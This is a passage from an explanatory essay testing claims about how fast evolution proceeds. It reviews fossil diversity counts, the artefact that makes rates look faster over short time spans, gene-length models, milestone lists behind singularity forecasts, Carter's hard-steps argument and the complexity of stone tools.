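| First animal fossils | 0.574 | | dated rocks |

On these dates, at least 1.1 billion years separate the first sexual eukaryotes from the first animal fossils.

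### A billion years with few species

Tang and colleagues counted eukaryotic species through the Proterozoic, the eon from 2,500 to 539 million years ago, and into the Cambrian period that followed. They collected records of 2,731 fossil species from 263 sequences of rock. They used a computer program to search for the order of first and last appearances that best fitted all the sequences at once. They then used dated layers to turn that order into a timeline.

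The number of species rose only slightly between about 1,800 and 800 million years ago, a time geologists call the "boring billion". Fewer than 15 species appeared in any half-million years before the Ediacaran period, which began 635 million years ago, and for long stretches almost none did. Diversity then climbed fast and became unstable. About 64% of species disappeared in the eight million years after a glaciation 581 million years ago. The number of species recovered, fell twice more, and reached a new high in the Cambrian.

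Steady compound growth can also look flat for a long time and then steep, but it does not by itself explain the Ediacaran rise. If 10 species doubled every 300 million years, there would be about 50 after 700 million years and 100 after a billion, so more than half the increase would come in the last 300 million years. Tang and colleagues also divided the number of new species by the number already present, and this rate was very low for most of the boring billion and much higher in the Ediacaran. The rate was also high and erratic before 1,600 million years ago, but so few species are known from then that a few new ones are enough to make it high.

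Poor preservation might have produced the same pattern. Tang and colleagues therefore resampled their data, reduced every period to the same number of records, adjusted for the number of rock sequences and left out fossils that might not be eukaryotes. The main pattern remained each time. Overall, diversity was almost unrelated to how much rock survives from each period. Soft-bodied organisms that never fossilised can't be counted by any test of this kind. Tang and colleagues argue that the Proterozoic record may be "more or less uniformly poor", in which case comparisons within it are still valid.

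Sandin and colleagues used DNA, much of it from organisms known only from sequences in water, soil and sediment, to build family trees of nearly 76,000 types of eukaryote and estimate when the branches formed. Most of the main groups arose between about 1.6 and 1.1 billion years ago and diversified slowly but steadily, starting nearly 800 million years before fossils show a comparable variety of forms. The group that includes red algae and green plants diversified fastest at first, which Sandin and colleagues attribute to its acquisition of plastids.

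The two studies measure different things. An old lineage can be rare or live where fossils seldom form, and Tang and colleagues themselves suggest a long delay between the origin of the main groups and their rise to dominance. The DNA study is also limited, because it uses only lineages with living descendants and infers extinctions from a model. Still, neither study found a burst of new species soon after the last common ancestor.

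Neither study can show how the pace of evolution changed when sex appeared, because sexual eukaryotes already existed by about the time their data begin. Testing claim (d) requires comparing these eukaryotes with their asexual ancestors, which left no countable series of species. Even with such a series, it is unclear what to expect. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky asked whether sex should produce more species or fewer, since it speeds up adaptation but also keeps a population together by mixing its genes. He expected sex to change the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one, which counts of Proterozoic species do not measure.

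### Why the rise came so late

Missing fossils explain part of the delay. The oldest known fossil of a group is almost always younger than the group itself, and the gap should be large for small, soft cells in rocks more than a billion years old. But Tang and colleagues' tests make it unlikely that poor preservation hides diversity as high as the Ediacaran's.

Oxygen is the most popular environmental explanation. It built up in the atmosphere between about 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago, but most of the ocean still lacked it for more than a billion years. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen. Their fossils first appear 574 million years ago, at the start of a large disturbance in the carbon cycle that some geologists attribute to oxygen reaching the deep sea. Tang and colleagues consider a causal link possible, but others dispute the cause of the disturbance, and many of the older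 environmental records are too coarsely dated to show what came first. Tang and colleagues also regard the global glaciations between about 720 and 635 million years ago as a major influence, because patterns of diversity differ so much before and after them.

Relations between species may have mattered as much. *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History* gives a total of only 30 to 40 kinds of eukaryote for the middle of the Proterozoic, many of which lasted for hundreds of millions of years. The first fossils of probable predators on other eukaryotes date from between 800 and 750 million years ago, as do scales that may have been armour. Holes in older microfossils suggest that some cells were already attacking others more than 900 million years ago. Once predators exist, a better defence favours a better attack, so each product creates an opening for the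 next. This is claim (b), and it requires no change in the process. In the Cambrian, animals and single-celled eukaryotes diversified together, which Tang and colleagues attribute to grazing and predation. They found no such link in the Ediacaran.

Sex may also have been necessary for the later rise but not sufficient. Gray and Goddard's experiment gives this idea some support, because sex helped their yeast only in stressful conditions. Sex might likewise have had little benefit during a billion years of stable conditions. *Proterozoic microfossils continue to provide new insights* notes that only eukaryotes have evolved complex multicellularity, and all living eukaryotes descend from a sexual ancestor.

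But that ancestor passed on mitochondria, introns and an internal skeleton along with sex, and any of these might have been the necessary part. All complex organisms inherited the whole set from one source, so their history is a single case. Even a sharp acceleration right after the last common ancestor would not have shown that sex was responsible. The idea that sex only made a later acceleration possible is also weaker than claim (d), because the arrival of sex need not have changed the pace and a delay of any length would fit.

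### Rates in the Cambrian explosion

The Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal body plans first appear as fossils, is the most famous case of fast evolution. Yudkowsky recalled an argument that it looks fast only in hindsight, because the lineages that separated then have since become very different. At the time, they may have differed no more than related species do today.

In *Rates of Phenotypic and Genomic Evolution during the Cambrian Explosion*, Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013) compared the anatomy and genes of many species of arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs. They used clock methods to estimate how much change occurred on each branch of the family tree, which let them separate early change from late. During the Cambrian explosion, anatomy evolved about four times as fast as it did afterwards, and genes about five and a half times as fast.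 These figures changed little when they assumed that the group was much older or younger. Even the fastest rates were within what natural selection can produce in living species.

The arthropods reproduced sexually before, during and after the explosion. Their evolution sped up several-fold and then slowed down again with no known change in the process, perhaps because many ways of living were unoccupied at first. In Yudkowsky's terms, this was a change in slope. Such a change can evidently affect the pace as much as sex did in the yeast experiments, so a change in pace of this size in the fossil record does not indicate that the process changed.

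Tang and colleagues' curve has a tall spike about 520 million years ago that is an accident of preservation. It coincides with the Chengjiang fossils of China, which preserve soft tissue unusually well. When they left out species known only from very short intervals, the spike disappeared but the broader Cambrian increase remained.

### Why rates look faster over short spans

Measured rates of evolution also depend on the time span of the measurement. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed this in *Rates of Evolution* (1983) by comparing several hundred rates in darwins, a unit in which one darwin means change by a factor of about 2.7 per million years. Selection experiments lasting a few years gave rates of tens of thousands of darwins, while fossil lineages followed for millions of years typically gave less than one. The experimental rates could not have continued for long, because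 animals such as mice would have become impossibly large.

One cause is that evolution reverses direction. If a bird's beak grows by 1 mm in a dry decade and shrinks by 1 mm in the next, the rate is 0.1 mm a year over either decade but zero over the full 20 years.

Measurement errors have the same effect, even when evolution is steady. Suppose a shell lengthens by 1 mm every million years, and each comparison of two fossils overstates the growth by 0.5 mm.

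| Time between fossils | True change | Measured change | Apparent rate per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 10 mm | 10.5 mm | 1.05 mm |
| 1 million years | 1 mm | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| 100,000 years | 0.1 mm | 0.6 mm | 6 mm |
| 1,000 years | 0.001 mm | 0.501 mm | 501 mm |

The error stays the same size, but dividing it by a shorter time makes evolution look faster. Errors in the other direction do not cancel this out, because researchers usually record the size of a change but not its direction. Over 100,000 years, an error of −0.5 mm would still give an apparent rate of 4 mm per million years.

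Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, found the pattern in rates of DNA change, trait change, and lineage splitting and extinction. They considered both statistical errors and real features of evolution as possible causes. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that the pattern is mostly an artefact. They shuffled the recorded amounts of change among the time intervals, which destroys any real connection between the two, and got nearly the same curve.

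This matters for any claim that evolution has accelerated, because recent events are usually easier to date closely than ancient ones. In Tang and colleagues' timeline, the average gap between successive dated levels is about 6.6 million years before the Ediacaran and 0.2 million years within it. They calculated all their rates over equal half-million-year steps, which removes the crudest form of the problem, but they could still have missed a brief burst of evolution in the older record. Sandin and colleagues' trees show speciation rates rising steadily towards the present in every large group, but the artefact would produce the same pattern. For the same reason, comparing the speed of yeast evolution over a thousand generations with that of a fossil lineage can't show that evolution was once slower.

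### Complexity and the liver fluke

Counting species doesn't measure whether organisms became better or more complex, which is closer to what most people mean by progress. Williams's example of the liver fluke, which goes through a series of different bodies, shows how hard that would be to measure.

An adult fluke would rank far below a sheep if scored by its organs or types of cell, but the fluke might not if the score counted its bodies at every stage of life. Success in competition gives another ranking. Williams remarked that fishery biologists feared "archaic" fishes such as the lamprey because they competed so well.

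Measures taken from the genome are more objective, but they give different results. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred* compares the number of genes with the length of the genome in more than 24,000 entries from a public database. Among bacteria and archaea, the two rise almost in proportion. Among eukaryotes, a genome ten times as long has only about twice as many genes, so the increase in complexity would look very different depending on whether it was measured by gene number or genome length.

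### Gene length and the limits of protein search

Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, used the average length of a species' genes as their measure. They argue that evolution reached a limit on its ability to find new proteins and got past it by changing how cells regulate genes. If they are right, this is the kind of change in process Yudkowsky had in mind, although it isn't one of his examples.

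They began with gene lengths from 33,627 genomes. In nearly every species, most genes are fairly short and a few are very long, in the pattern that arises when many random factors multiply together. Their model therefore takes a gene at random, multiplies its length by a random number that is slightly above 1 on average, and repeats this many times. The average length then grows exponentially:

L = 554 × e^(0.00101t)

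Here L is the average gene length in bases and t is the time in millions of years since the last common ancestor of all life, which they place 3.6 billion years ago. Average length doubles about every 690 million years.

Muro and colleagues compared average gene length with average protein length in 6,519 species. Three bases specify one amino acid, the unit from which cells build proteins. In bacteria and archaea, proteins therefore have about a third as many amino acids as genes have bases, and species with longer genes have longer proteins. This relationship ends when genes average about 1,500 bases and proteins about 500 amino acids. Beyond that point, genes keep getting longer but proteins do not, and nearly all the extra length is non-coding. Zebrafish genes average about 31,000 bases and zebrafish proteins only 538 amino acids, so roughly 95% of an average gene is non-coding.

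Muro and colleagues attribute the threshold to the difficulty of searching for longer proteins. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so each one added to a protein multiplies the number of possible sequences by 20. In their account, finding still longer proteins eventually became infeasible. Introns offered another way to produce new functions, because a cell can cut and rejoin the working copy of one gene in different ways to make several proteins. Introns would meet the earlier test for a meta-level innovation, since they change what a mutation can produce.

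They call the shift a phase transition because the non-coding share stays near zero up to a critical point and then rises steeply but without a jump, much as a magnet gains strength when it cools past a critical temperature. Species near the threshold also vary unusually widely in their non-coding share, as physicists would expect. They call it algorithmic because some computer searches, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, go from easy to hard and back to easy as the problem changes. To measure hardness in evolution, they divided the time taken to reach a given gene length by that length. This ratio peaks at about 1,500 bases, a length the model reaches a billion years after the start, or 2.6 billion years ago.

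In the model, hardness rises from 0.58 million years per base at a length of 1,000 to 0.66 at 1,500, then falls to 0.44 at 5,000. This peak is weaker evidence than it seems, because anything that grows exponentially gives such a peak when it reaches about 2.7 times its starting size, whether or not anything was hard to find. The starting length here is 554, and 2.7 times that is very close to the threshold in the protein data. This match is more interesting, because Muro and colleagues estimated the starting length from how gene lengths vary within species, but it is a single match and could be a coincidence.

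The timeline is also inferred, because all 6,519 species are alive today. Muro and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their task to reconstructing a race from a "photo finish". They dated each group by when its lineage split from the one leading to humans, so living bacteria stand in for very early life. But bacteria have been evolving for as long as our own lineage has, and their genes are still short. If genes lengthen by the same multiplying process in all lineages, something must have stopped it in bacteria.

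No one measured how hard it is to find a longer protein, either. *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life* gives median lengths of 270 amino acids in bacteria, 242 in archaea and 353 in eukaryotes. Lengths may vary so little because long proteins take more energy to make and more time to fold, which would limit length even if long proteins were easy to find. Introns might also have spread by chance. In small populations, selection is too weak to remove slightly harmful DNA, so non-coding sequence can accumulate before it has any use.

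*Eukaryotic cell emerged as evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025), Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's announcement of the study, presents the transition as having made sex and multicellularity possible. Kay and colleagues' dates are consistent with this order, because genes for the machinery that removes introns seem to have begun duplicating before the mitochondrion arrived. But if the transition happened 2.6 billion years ago, the Ediacaran rise in diversity came almost two billion years later, an even longer delay than the one after sex.

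## Lists of milestones and the case that process changes are rare

The fossil record covers only life, and economic statistics cover only recent human history. A few authors have tried to join the two by listing turning points from the origin of life to the present and measuring the gaps between them. The gaps shrink with striking regularity. This could be because results accelerate, or simply because authors know more about recent events than about old ones.

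The longest steps in these lists also support a separate argument that the great events in evolution were improbable. This argument is relevant to claim (c), that few innovations alter the process.

### Two lists with shrinking gaps

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed 19 "biospheric revolutions". They run from the origin of life four billion years ago, through the Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools and farming, to an "information revolution" in 1950. Each phase lasted a little over a third as long as the one before it, which Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, expressed in a formula:

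t_n = t* − T/α^n

Here t_n is the date of revolution number n, with the origin of life as number 0, and T is the length of the whole period. Each phase is shorter than the last by a factor of α, and t* is the date at which the gaps between revolutions shrink to zero. The best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15. Continuing the series from 1950 with these values puts the next revolutions in about 1984, 1996 and 2001, with infinitely many more before 2004. Since infinitely many revolutions can't happen in that time, the formula can describe only the past.

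Panov called the formula a description, not a theory, but he also extended it backwards in time. He calculated that the chemical evolution that led to life should have taken five to seven billion years, although on Earth it seems to have taken less than 200 million. He suggested that this evolution began on older planets. A simpler explanation is that the formula does not hold beyond the events he fitted it to.

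At about the same time, Theodore Modis in Geneva compiled 27 "canonical milestones", from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted them in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His chart shows the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line.

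Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that this acceleration is faster than the exponential one Kurzweil described. The number of milestones per year is close to 2.054/(2029 − t) in Modis's list and 1.886/(2027 − t) in Panov's, where t is the calendar year. Both formulas are hyperbolas, which become infinite at a finite date. By the first formula, milestones arrived about once a millennium around AD 29 and about once a century around 1829.

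### How memory can produce a straight line

Panov acknowledged that there is "no exact method" for choosing the events, and the choice alone can create the appearance of acceleration. Suppose that important events have always happened at a steady rate of one a year, but an author recalls only two for each tenfold increase in age, and so lists events from 1,000, 316, 100, 32, 10, 3.2 and 1 years ago. The gaps are 684, 216, 68, 22, 6.8 and 2.2 years. Each gap is 68% of the age of the event that begins it, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's kind of chart. The list also fits Panov's formula, with α = 3.16 and an end date of today. An author who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found an end date of 1500.

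It is understandable that authors choose events in this way, because more evidence survives from recent times and differences close to our own lives seem more important. Modis, for example, combined the Cambrian explosion and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles into a single milestone, though together they span more than 200 million years. He counted the Industrial Revolution as one milestone and the arrival of cars, radio and aeroplanes as another.

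Sorting both lists by age shows how closely they follow the pattern.

| Age of events, in years | Panov | Modis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 2 | 4 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 2 | 3 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 3 | 4 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
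| under 10 | 0 | 1 |

A real hyperbolic acceleration would also give nearly even counts, so we cannot tell from the table whether the acceleration in the lists is real or comes from how people tend to choose milestones.

Korotayev's curves account for more than 99.8% of the variation in both lists, but this close fit does not help either. The gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, because the next event on the list must also lie in the past. An event from 100 years ago, for example, cannot be followed by a gap of 1,000 years. When the events' ages span nine or ten powers of ten, this limit alone forces the gaps to shrink towards the present.

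### Do independent lists agree?

Korotayev's main defence is that Modis and Panov worked independently. They shared no sources, and most of Panov's were Russian. Their lists also differ a good deal, and only the origin of life has the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven, and few correspond. Yet the two formulas are almost identical, which Korotayev takes as evidence of a real regularity in the evolution of complexity.

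This agreement is less impressive because the two men picked different events. The memory explanation predicts this result, since any two authors who choose two to four events for each tenfold span will get nearly the same curve, whichever events they choose. Using different sources does not remove a habit that both authors share. The end date is also less stable than it seems, because Panov's list gives 2004 by his own method and 2027 by Korotayev's.

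A better test would compare lists from different centuries. If the acceleration is real, a list drawn up in 1800 should point to roughly the same end date as a modern one. If memory produces the pattern, lists written later should point to later end dates.

Korotayev also points out that world population, which does not depend on anyone's choice of events, followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s, with an end date of 2027. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, reply that the resemblance is misleading, because total population follows a hyperbola, while for milestones only the rate does and the total grows as a logarithm. They consider a reliable end date "almost impossible" to estimate. An estimate from population data up to Charlemagne's time would have put the end date 300 years later, and one from data up to Napoleon's time would have put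 it 30 years later.

Bellina and colleagues do show how a steady process could generate such curves. In their model, any set of existing elements may combine into a new one, though large sets are less likely to. The number of milestones, M, then grows as

dM/dt = ν · e^(βM)

where ν (nu) sets the time scale and β (beta) depends on how readily combinations succeed. Both stay constant, yet the rate of new milestones rises hyperbolically. This is claim (b) in a very strong form, since the products accelerate only because there are more of them to combine. If the model advances in separate steps instead of continuously, growth is still explosive but M never becomes infinite. The model fits both lists, but that is weak support for it because the lists may reflect their authors' choices.

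Even at face value, the curves would give little support to claim (d), that change is faster after each change of process. The claim predicts a bend at the origins of sex, language, farming and science, but a single smooth formula passes through all four. The lists may be too coarse to show such bends, though, since they have only two or three events in each tenfold span of time.

A list made by a fixed rule can show the opposite trend. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij and his colleague Tracy Thomson catalogued 96 physical traits unique to molluscs, such as coiled shells and the toothed tongue. According to UC Davis, where they work, 46 of these arose in the first 96 million years of molluscan history and 50 in the next 444 million. The pace fell from about one every two million years to one every nine million, even as the number of species rose. It recovered somewhat after mass extinctions,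 perhaps because they changed the conditions that had put unusual designs at a disadvantage. The catalogue covers only one group of animals and one kind of novelty, but Vermeij and Thomson had to count every trait that met their definition, including minor ones.

### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime. That lifetime depends on how fast the Sun burns hydrogen, not on biology, so it is odd that evolution took about as long. If intelligent life usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, but any observers must live on one of the few where it evolved in time, and there it probably evolved late. Carter concluded that at least one necessary step was "hard", meaning that the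 average wait for it is longer than the time available.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, sets out the mathematics. Suppose that n hard steps must occur in order within a window of length τ (tau), and that each has a small, constant chance of happening per year. The chance of completing them all by time t is then proportional to t^n. On the rare planets that succeed, step number r happens on average at

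τ · r/(n + 1).

This formula does not depend on how difficult the steps are. If a step is very unlikely to happen during the window, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in it. The dates of the steps therefore behave like n points placed at random on a line, which divide it into n + 1 parts of equal average length.

For example, suppose a planet has a window of six billion years to complete two steps in a fixed order, one with an average wait of 100 billion years and the other with an average wait of 10,000 billion. Only about one planet in 56,000 completes both. On those planets, the first step happens on average two billion years into the window and the second four billion years in, whether the easier step or the one that is a hundred times harder must come first.

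The formula can also be used to estimate the number of steps, n, because the time left after the last one should average τ/(n + 1). Climate models suggest that about one billion years of a window of nearly six billion remain before the ageing Sun makes the Earth too hot for complex life. Carter therefore favours five or six hard steps. His candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis by cyanobacteria, eukaryotes, sex, animals and humans.

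The spacing of the steps is a weak test of the model, because the date of the third step has a standard deviation of about a billion years, while the average gap, with six steps in six billion years, is about 860 million. Carter dates the origin of sex to 1.2 billion years ago. The genetic evidence in the previous section puts it at least half a billion years earlier, which also fits the model.

Carter's and Panov's lists cover the same history, but Carter's steps are roughly evenly spaced, while the gaps between Panov's revolutions shrink steadily. The difference comes almost entirely from which events each chose. Panov put 16 of his 19 revolutions in the last 250 million years, while Carter put only one step there.

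Hard steps would also hide a change in the speed of evolution. If sex made the origin of animals a thousand times more likely in any given year, but still unlikely within the window, many more planets would have animals. But on the planets where intelligent life eventually evolved, the first animals would still appear at the same average date. The billion-year delay between sex and animals would then not be evidence against claim (d).

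### How improbable were the steps?

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, instead took four transitions (life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence) and used their dates to estimate the average wait for each. Their prior, the probabilities they assigned before looking at the dates, treated every order of magnitude of the wait as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then updated it on the dates, allowing for the fact that only planets where all four transitions happened have observers.

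The dates rule out very short expected waits but not long ones, because a planet that produced intelligent life would have the same record whether the expected wait was a trillion years or a trillion trillion. In the main version with four transitions, the final probability that a planet like Earth has better than a 1% chance of producing intelligent life was only 0.03%.

This result depends a good deal on the prior, which gave those favourable cases only 18% before the dates were taken into account. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recognise that the data cannot determine how much weight extremely long waits deserve, so they calculated what would reverse their conclusion. With three transitions, the average wait for each would have to be capped at about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that intelligent life has better than a 10% chance of arising. They consider that limit unreasonably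 strict. Finding a second, independent origin of any of the transitions would be far more informative, because it would rule out extremely long waits for that transition.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps, with each innovation coming reasonably soon after conditions allowed it. Carter had found it hard to imagine what could have delayed us if intelligent life evolves easily. Geologists can explain the delay by the fact that the Earth was uninhabitable for people for most of its history. Humans need at least 53–59% of the present level of oxygen, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. Eukaryotes need far less, but even that was probably unavailable until oxygen first built up in the atmosphere.

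Oxygen explains some of the delays better than others. There was enough oxygen for eukaryotes several hundred million years before the last common ancestor of those alive today. By some estimates, there was also enough for animals hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils. Mills and colleagues therefore expect that several conditions mattered together, including nutrients and temperature. Their argument also requires that the environmental changes were likely. If oxygen rose only by luck, the delayed steps would still be improbable, but for geological rather than biological reasons. They do not claim to have refuted Carter, but they suggest testing their view by checking whether oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older Earth-like planets, as it predicts.

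Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a version of this idea, in which the later transitions were impossible until oxygen rose. This made short waits more likely, but over 60% of the probability was still on cases where the chance of intelligent life was less than one in a trillion. They object to environmental explanations because one can always add enough assumptions to fit the timing of each event.

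The oxygen in the environmental account came from photosynthesis, an object-level innovation. If this waste product eventually made animals possible, then photosynthesis is an example of claim (b), with its effects unfolding over two billion years and no change in how variants arose.

### Innovations that arose only once

Much of the case for improbability is that life, eukaryotes and sex each seem to have originated once, whereas eyes evolved perhaps 40 times. In 2006 Vermeij questioned how reliable this evidence is. He compared 23 innovations that biologists thought unique with 55 that arose repeatedly. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports that the first group included the genetic code, sex, human language and feathers. Mills and colleagues recount that innovations in this group were significantly more likely than the repeated ones to be older than 540 million years.

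Vermeij argued that evidence of repeated origins disappears over time. When he looked at groups that had independently evolved the same feature fairly recently, between half and three quarters of those with a fossil record had five or fewer known species. Groups that small easily die out and leave nothing behind. After a billion years, a feature that arose ten times may survive in a single lineage and look unique. The same loss of evidence could exaggerate the slowdown in new molluscan traits.

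Mills and colleagues illustrate this with plastids. Biologists long thought these had come from free-living bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures from a different bacterium some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants that inherited the older plastid. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, no one would know about this second origin.

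Some innovations may really be unique without having been difficult, because the first lineage to evolve them kept others out. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* makes this argument about living on light. Bacteria evolved two unrelated ways to do this, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, the light-sensitive molecule also found in our eyes. Together, the two groups kept out lineages that were just beginning to use light. The argument is harder to apply to sex, because a photosynthetic cell takes light that a competitor needs, but a sexual lineage does not use up anything that another lineage would need to become sexual. If sex did arise more than once, the loss of the other sexual lineages seems a likelier explanation for why it looks unique.

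Evolutionary history restricts what can evolve again, at least in detail. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites evidence that the more distantly two species are related, the less often they evolve the same adaptation through the same genetic changes. But they may still evolve it through different ones, so we can infer little from this about whether sex or a genetic code would evolve again.

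### Smaller changes of process in nature

Counting only famous events inevitably gives a short list of process changes, because it leaves out many less famous features that also change how variants arise or how offspring inherit them.

Gene transfer is most widespread among bacteria. Some bacteria take up DNA from dead cells, some receive DNA through direct contact with another cell, and viruses sometimes accidentally carry bacterial DNA from one host to another. A bacterium can therefore gain a working gene in one step that its lineage would have taken a very long time to evolve. Distantly related bacteria use different machinery to transfer genes, so the ability probably arose several times.

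Other features concentrate mutation where it is useful. *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium of the human nose and throat, has short repeated sequences in genes that affect its surface. Cells often miscopy these repeats, which switches the genes on or off and helps some of the bacteria escape the immune system. The repeat that evolved in *Pseudomonas* in the laboratory worked in much the same way. Unrelated disease-causing bacteria have similar genes.

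Diversity-generating retroelements are more elaborate. Biologists discovered them in a virus that infects the bacterium behind whooping cough, and later found them in many bacteria and archaea. Each element contains a template sequence, which an enzyme copies with errors almost only at one of the four DNA letters. The altered copy then replaces part of a nearby gene. In the virus, that gene encodes the protein that attaches to the host, so altered copies can let the virus attach in new ways when its host changes. The template stays intact, so the process can repeat.

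Many bacteria and most archaea also have CRISPR systems, which insert pieces of viral DNA into the cell's genome and use them to recognise the virus later. The cell's descendants inherit these pieces, so an encounter with a virus directly creates a useful heritable variant, whereas ordinary mutation produces useful variants only by chance.

Vertebrates have their own way of generating varied immune receptors, and it evolved twice. In animals with jaws, developing immune cells cut and rejoin segments of genes to make an enormous range of receptors. Lampreys and hagfish, which have no jaws, assemble theirs from different parts. In both groups, cells whose receptors fit an invader multiply. But these changes do not reach eggs or sperm, so they do not change how the species evolves.

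Yudkowsky expected changes of process to be rare because selection favours them only if they bring a quick advantage. These examples are compatible with that premise, since viruses, hosts and immune systems change so fast that the ability to vary can bring an advantage within a few generations. The premise is sound, but such conditions are evidently common, so it does not make changes of process rare.

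Claim (c) can still be true of large changes. One could judge a change's size, without looking at its later effects, by how much of the genome it affects and whether it helps in conditions the lineage has never met. Mutable repeats affect a few genes and mostly restore earlier states. A diversity-generating element usually varies a small part of one or a few proteins. Sex reshuffles nearly the whole genome and can help in unfamiliar conditions. Bacterial gene transfer can also affect almost any part of the genome and can bring in genes from distant relatives, so it is both large by this standard and widespread.

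Few innovations of any kind have large effects, which may be why the list of major changes of process is short. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that many celebrated traits led to numerous new species in some groups but not in others, and that some took effect only after long delays. To show that changing the process makes a large effect more likely, as claim (d) implies, biologists would have to include minor and failed changes of process in their count and compare it with an equally complete count of ordinary adaptations.

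## Stone tools, language, farming and writing

In Yudkowsky's account, human invention is faster than natural selection because people build on what earlier generations learned. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. If it began a new epoch, technology should have changed slowly before it and faster afterwards. Researchers can test this over the whole of human evolution only with stone tools, because wood, hide and fibre rarely survive.

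### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of a technology by counting the different steps its makers used. For example, a toolmaker might strike a block of stone with a hard hammer, turn the block to strike it elsewhere, and trim the flakes. That counts as three steps, however often the toolmaker repeats them. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, list 33 steps, including using an anvil and heating the stone so that it flakes more easily. They looked for these steps in published descriptions of tools, with written rules for what counts as evidence of each. The 2024 study covers 62 ways of making tools from 57 sites, according to The Debrief's *600000 years ago a transfer of ancient knowledge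 kicked off a sudden* (2024).

They also estimated how complex tools can become without cumulative culture, to use as a baseline. The estimate came from the tools of other primates and from experiments in which novices made stone tools or toolmakers struck flakes at random. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), a thesis based on an earlier version of the data, gives details. Chimpanzees crack nuts in two steps, using a hammer and an anvil. Some chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo use six steps to make and maintain brush-tipped sticks for catching termites. Random flaking produced a sequence of five steps.

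The baseline runs from one to six steps. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* describe three periods:

| Period | Steps | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 | within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
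| since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 or 19 | mostly above it |

The longest known sequence thus grew by about 2 steps per million years before 600,000 years ago and by about 20 per million years afterwards. This pattern does not fit a constant percentage growth rate. At such a rate, a maximum that rose from 2 steps to 19 would have reached about 13 by 600,000 years ago, but no tool in the sample took more than 7 steps by then.

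The size of the change depends on the unit, as it does for other measures of A. There are about 237,000 ways to choose five steps from the list of 33, and about a billion ways to choose 15. Most of those combinations wouldn't produce a useful tool, but tripling the number of steps can still mean a far larger increase in what toolmakers could make.

### How firm is the date?

In his thesis, Paige concluded that tools had passed the baseline by about 1.8 million years ago, because toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda used seven steps. The later study used a stricter test, which required tools to be significantly more complex than the baseline. The baseline may also be too high. Young chimpanzees learn to make termite-fishing tools gradually over several years, and few master the whole procedure, so the six-step technique may already depend on some cumulative culture.

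Other measures also show an earlier rise. Researchers at Emory University (2021) recorded the actions involved in making tools and measured how far they could compress each record by replacing repeated patterns with rules. By this and other measures, making a hand axe was about twice as complex as making a simple flake. Toolmakers were making hand axes well over a million years ago. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* finds more layers of nested actions in hand-axe making than in simple flaking.

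The sample of old tools is small. Only 12 of the 56 sequences in Paige's thesis are more than 770,000 years old. Suppose that one technology in 20 had always been unusually complex. A sample of 12 would miss all such technologies 54% of the time, but a sample of 44, the number of later sequences, would do so only 10% of the time. So the longest known sequence would tend to be longer in the later period even if nothing had changed.

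To estimate when the maximum began to rise faster, Paige divided the record into 100,000-year intervals. From the original data, he estimated with 90% probability that the change came between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he allowed for errors in dates and step counts, and reduced the recent sample to the same density as the older one, the range widened to almost the entire 3.3 million years, although the most likely dates were still within the last million.

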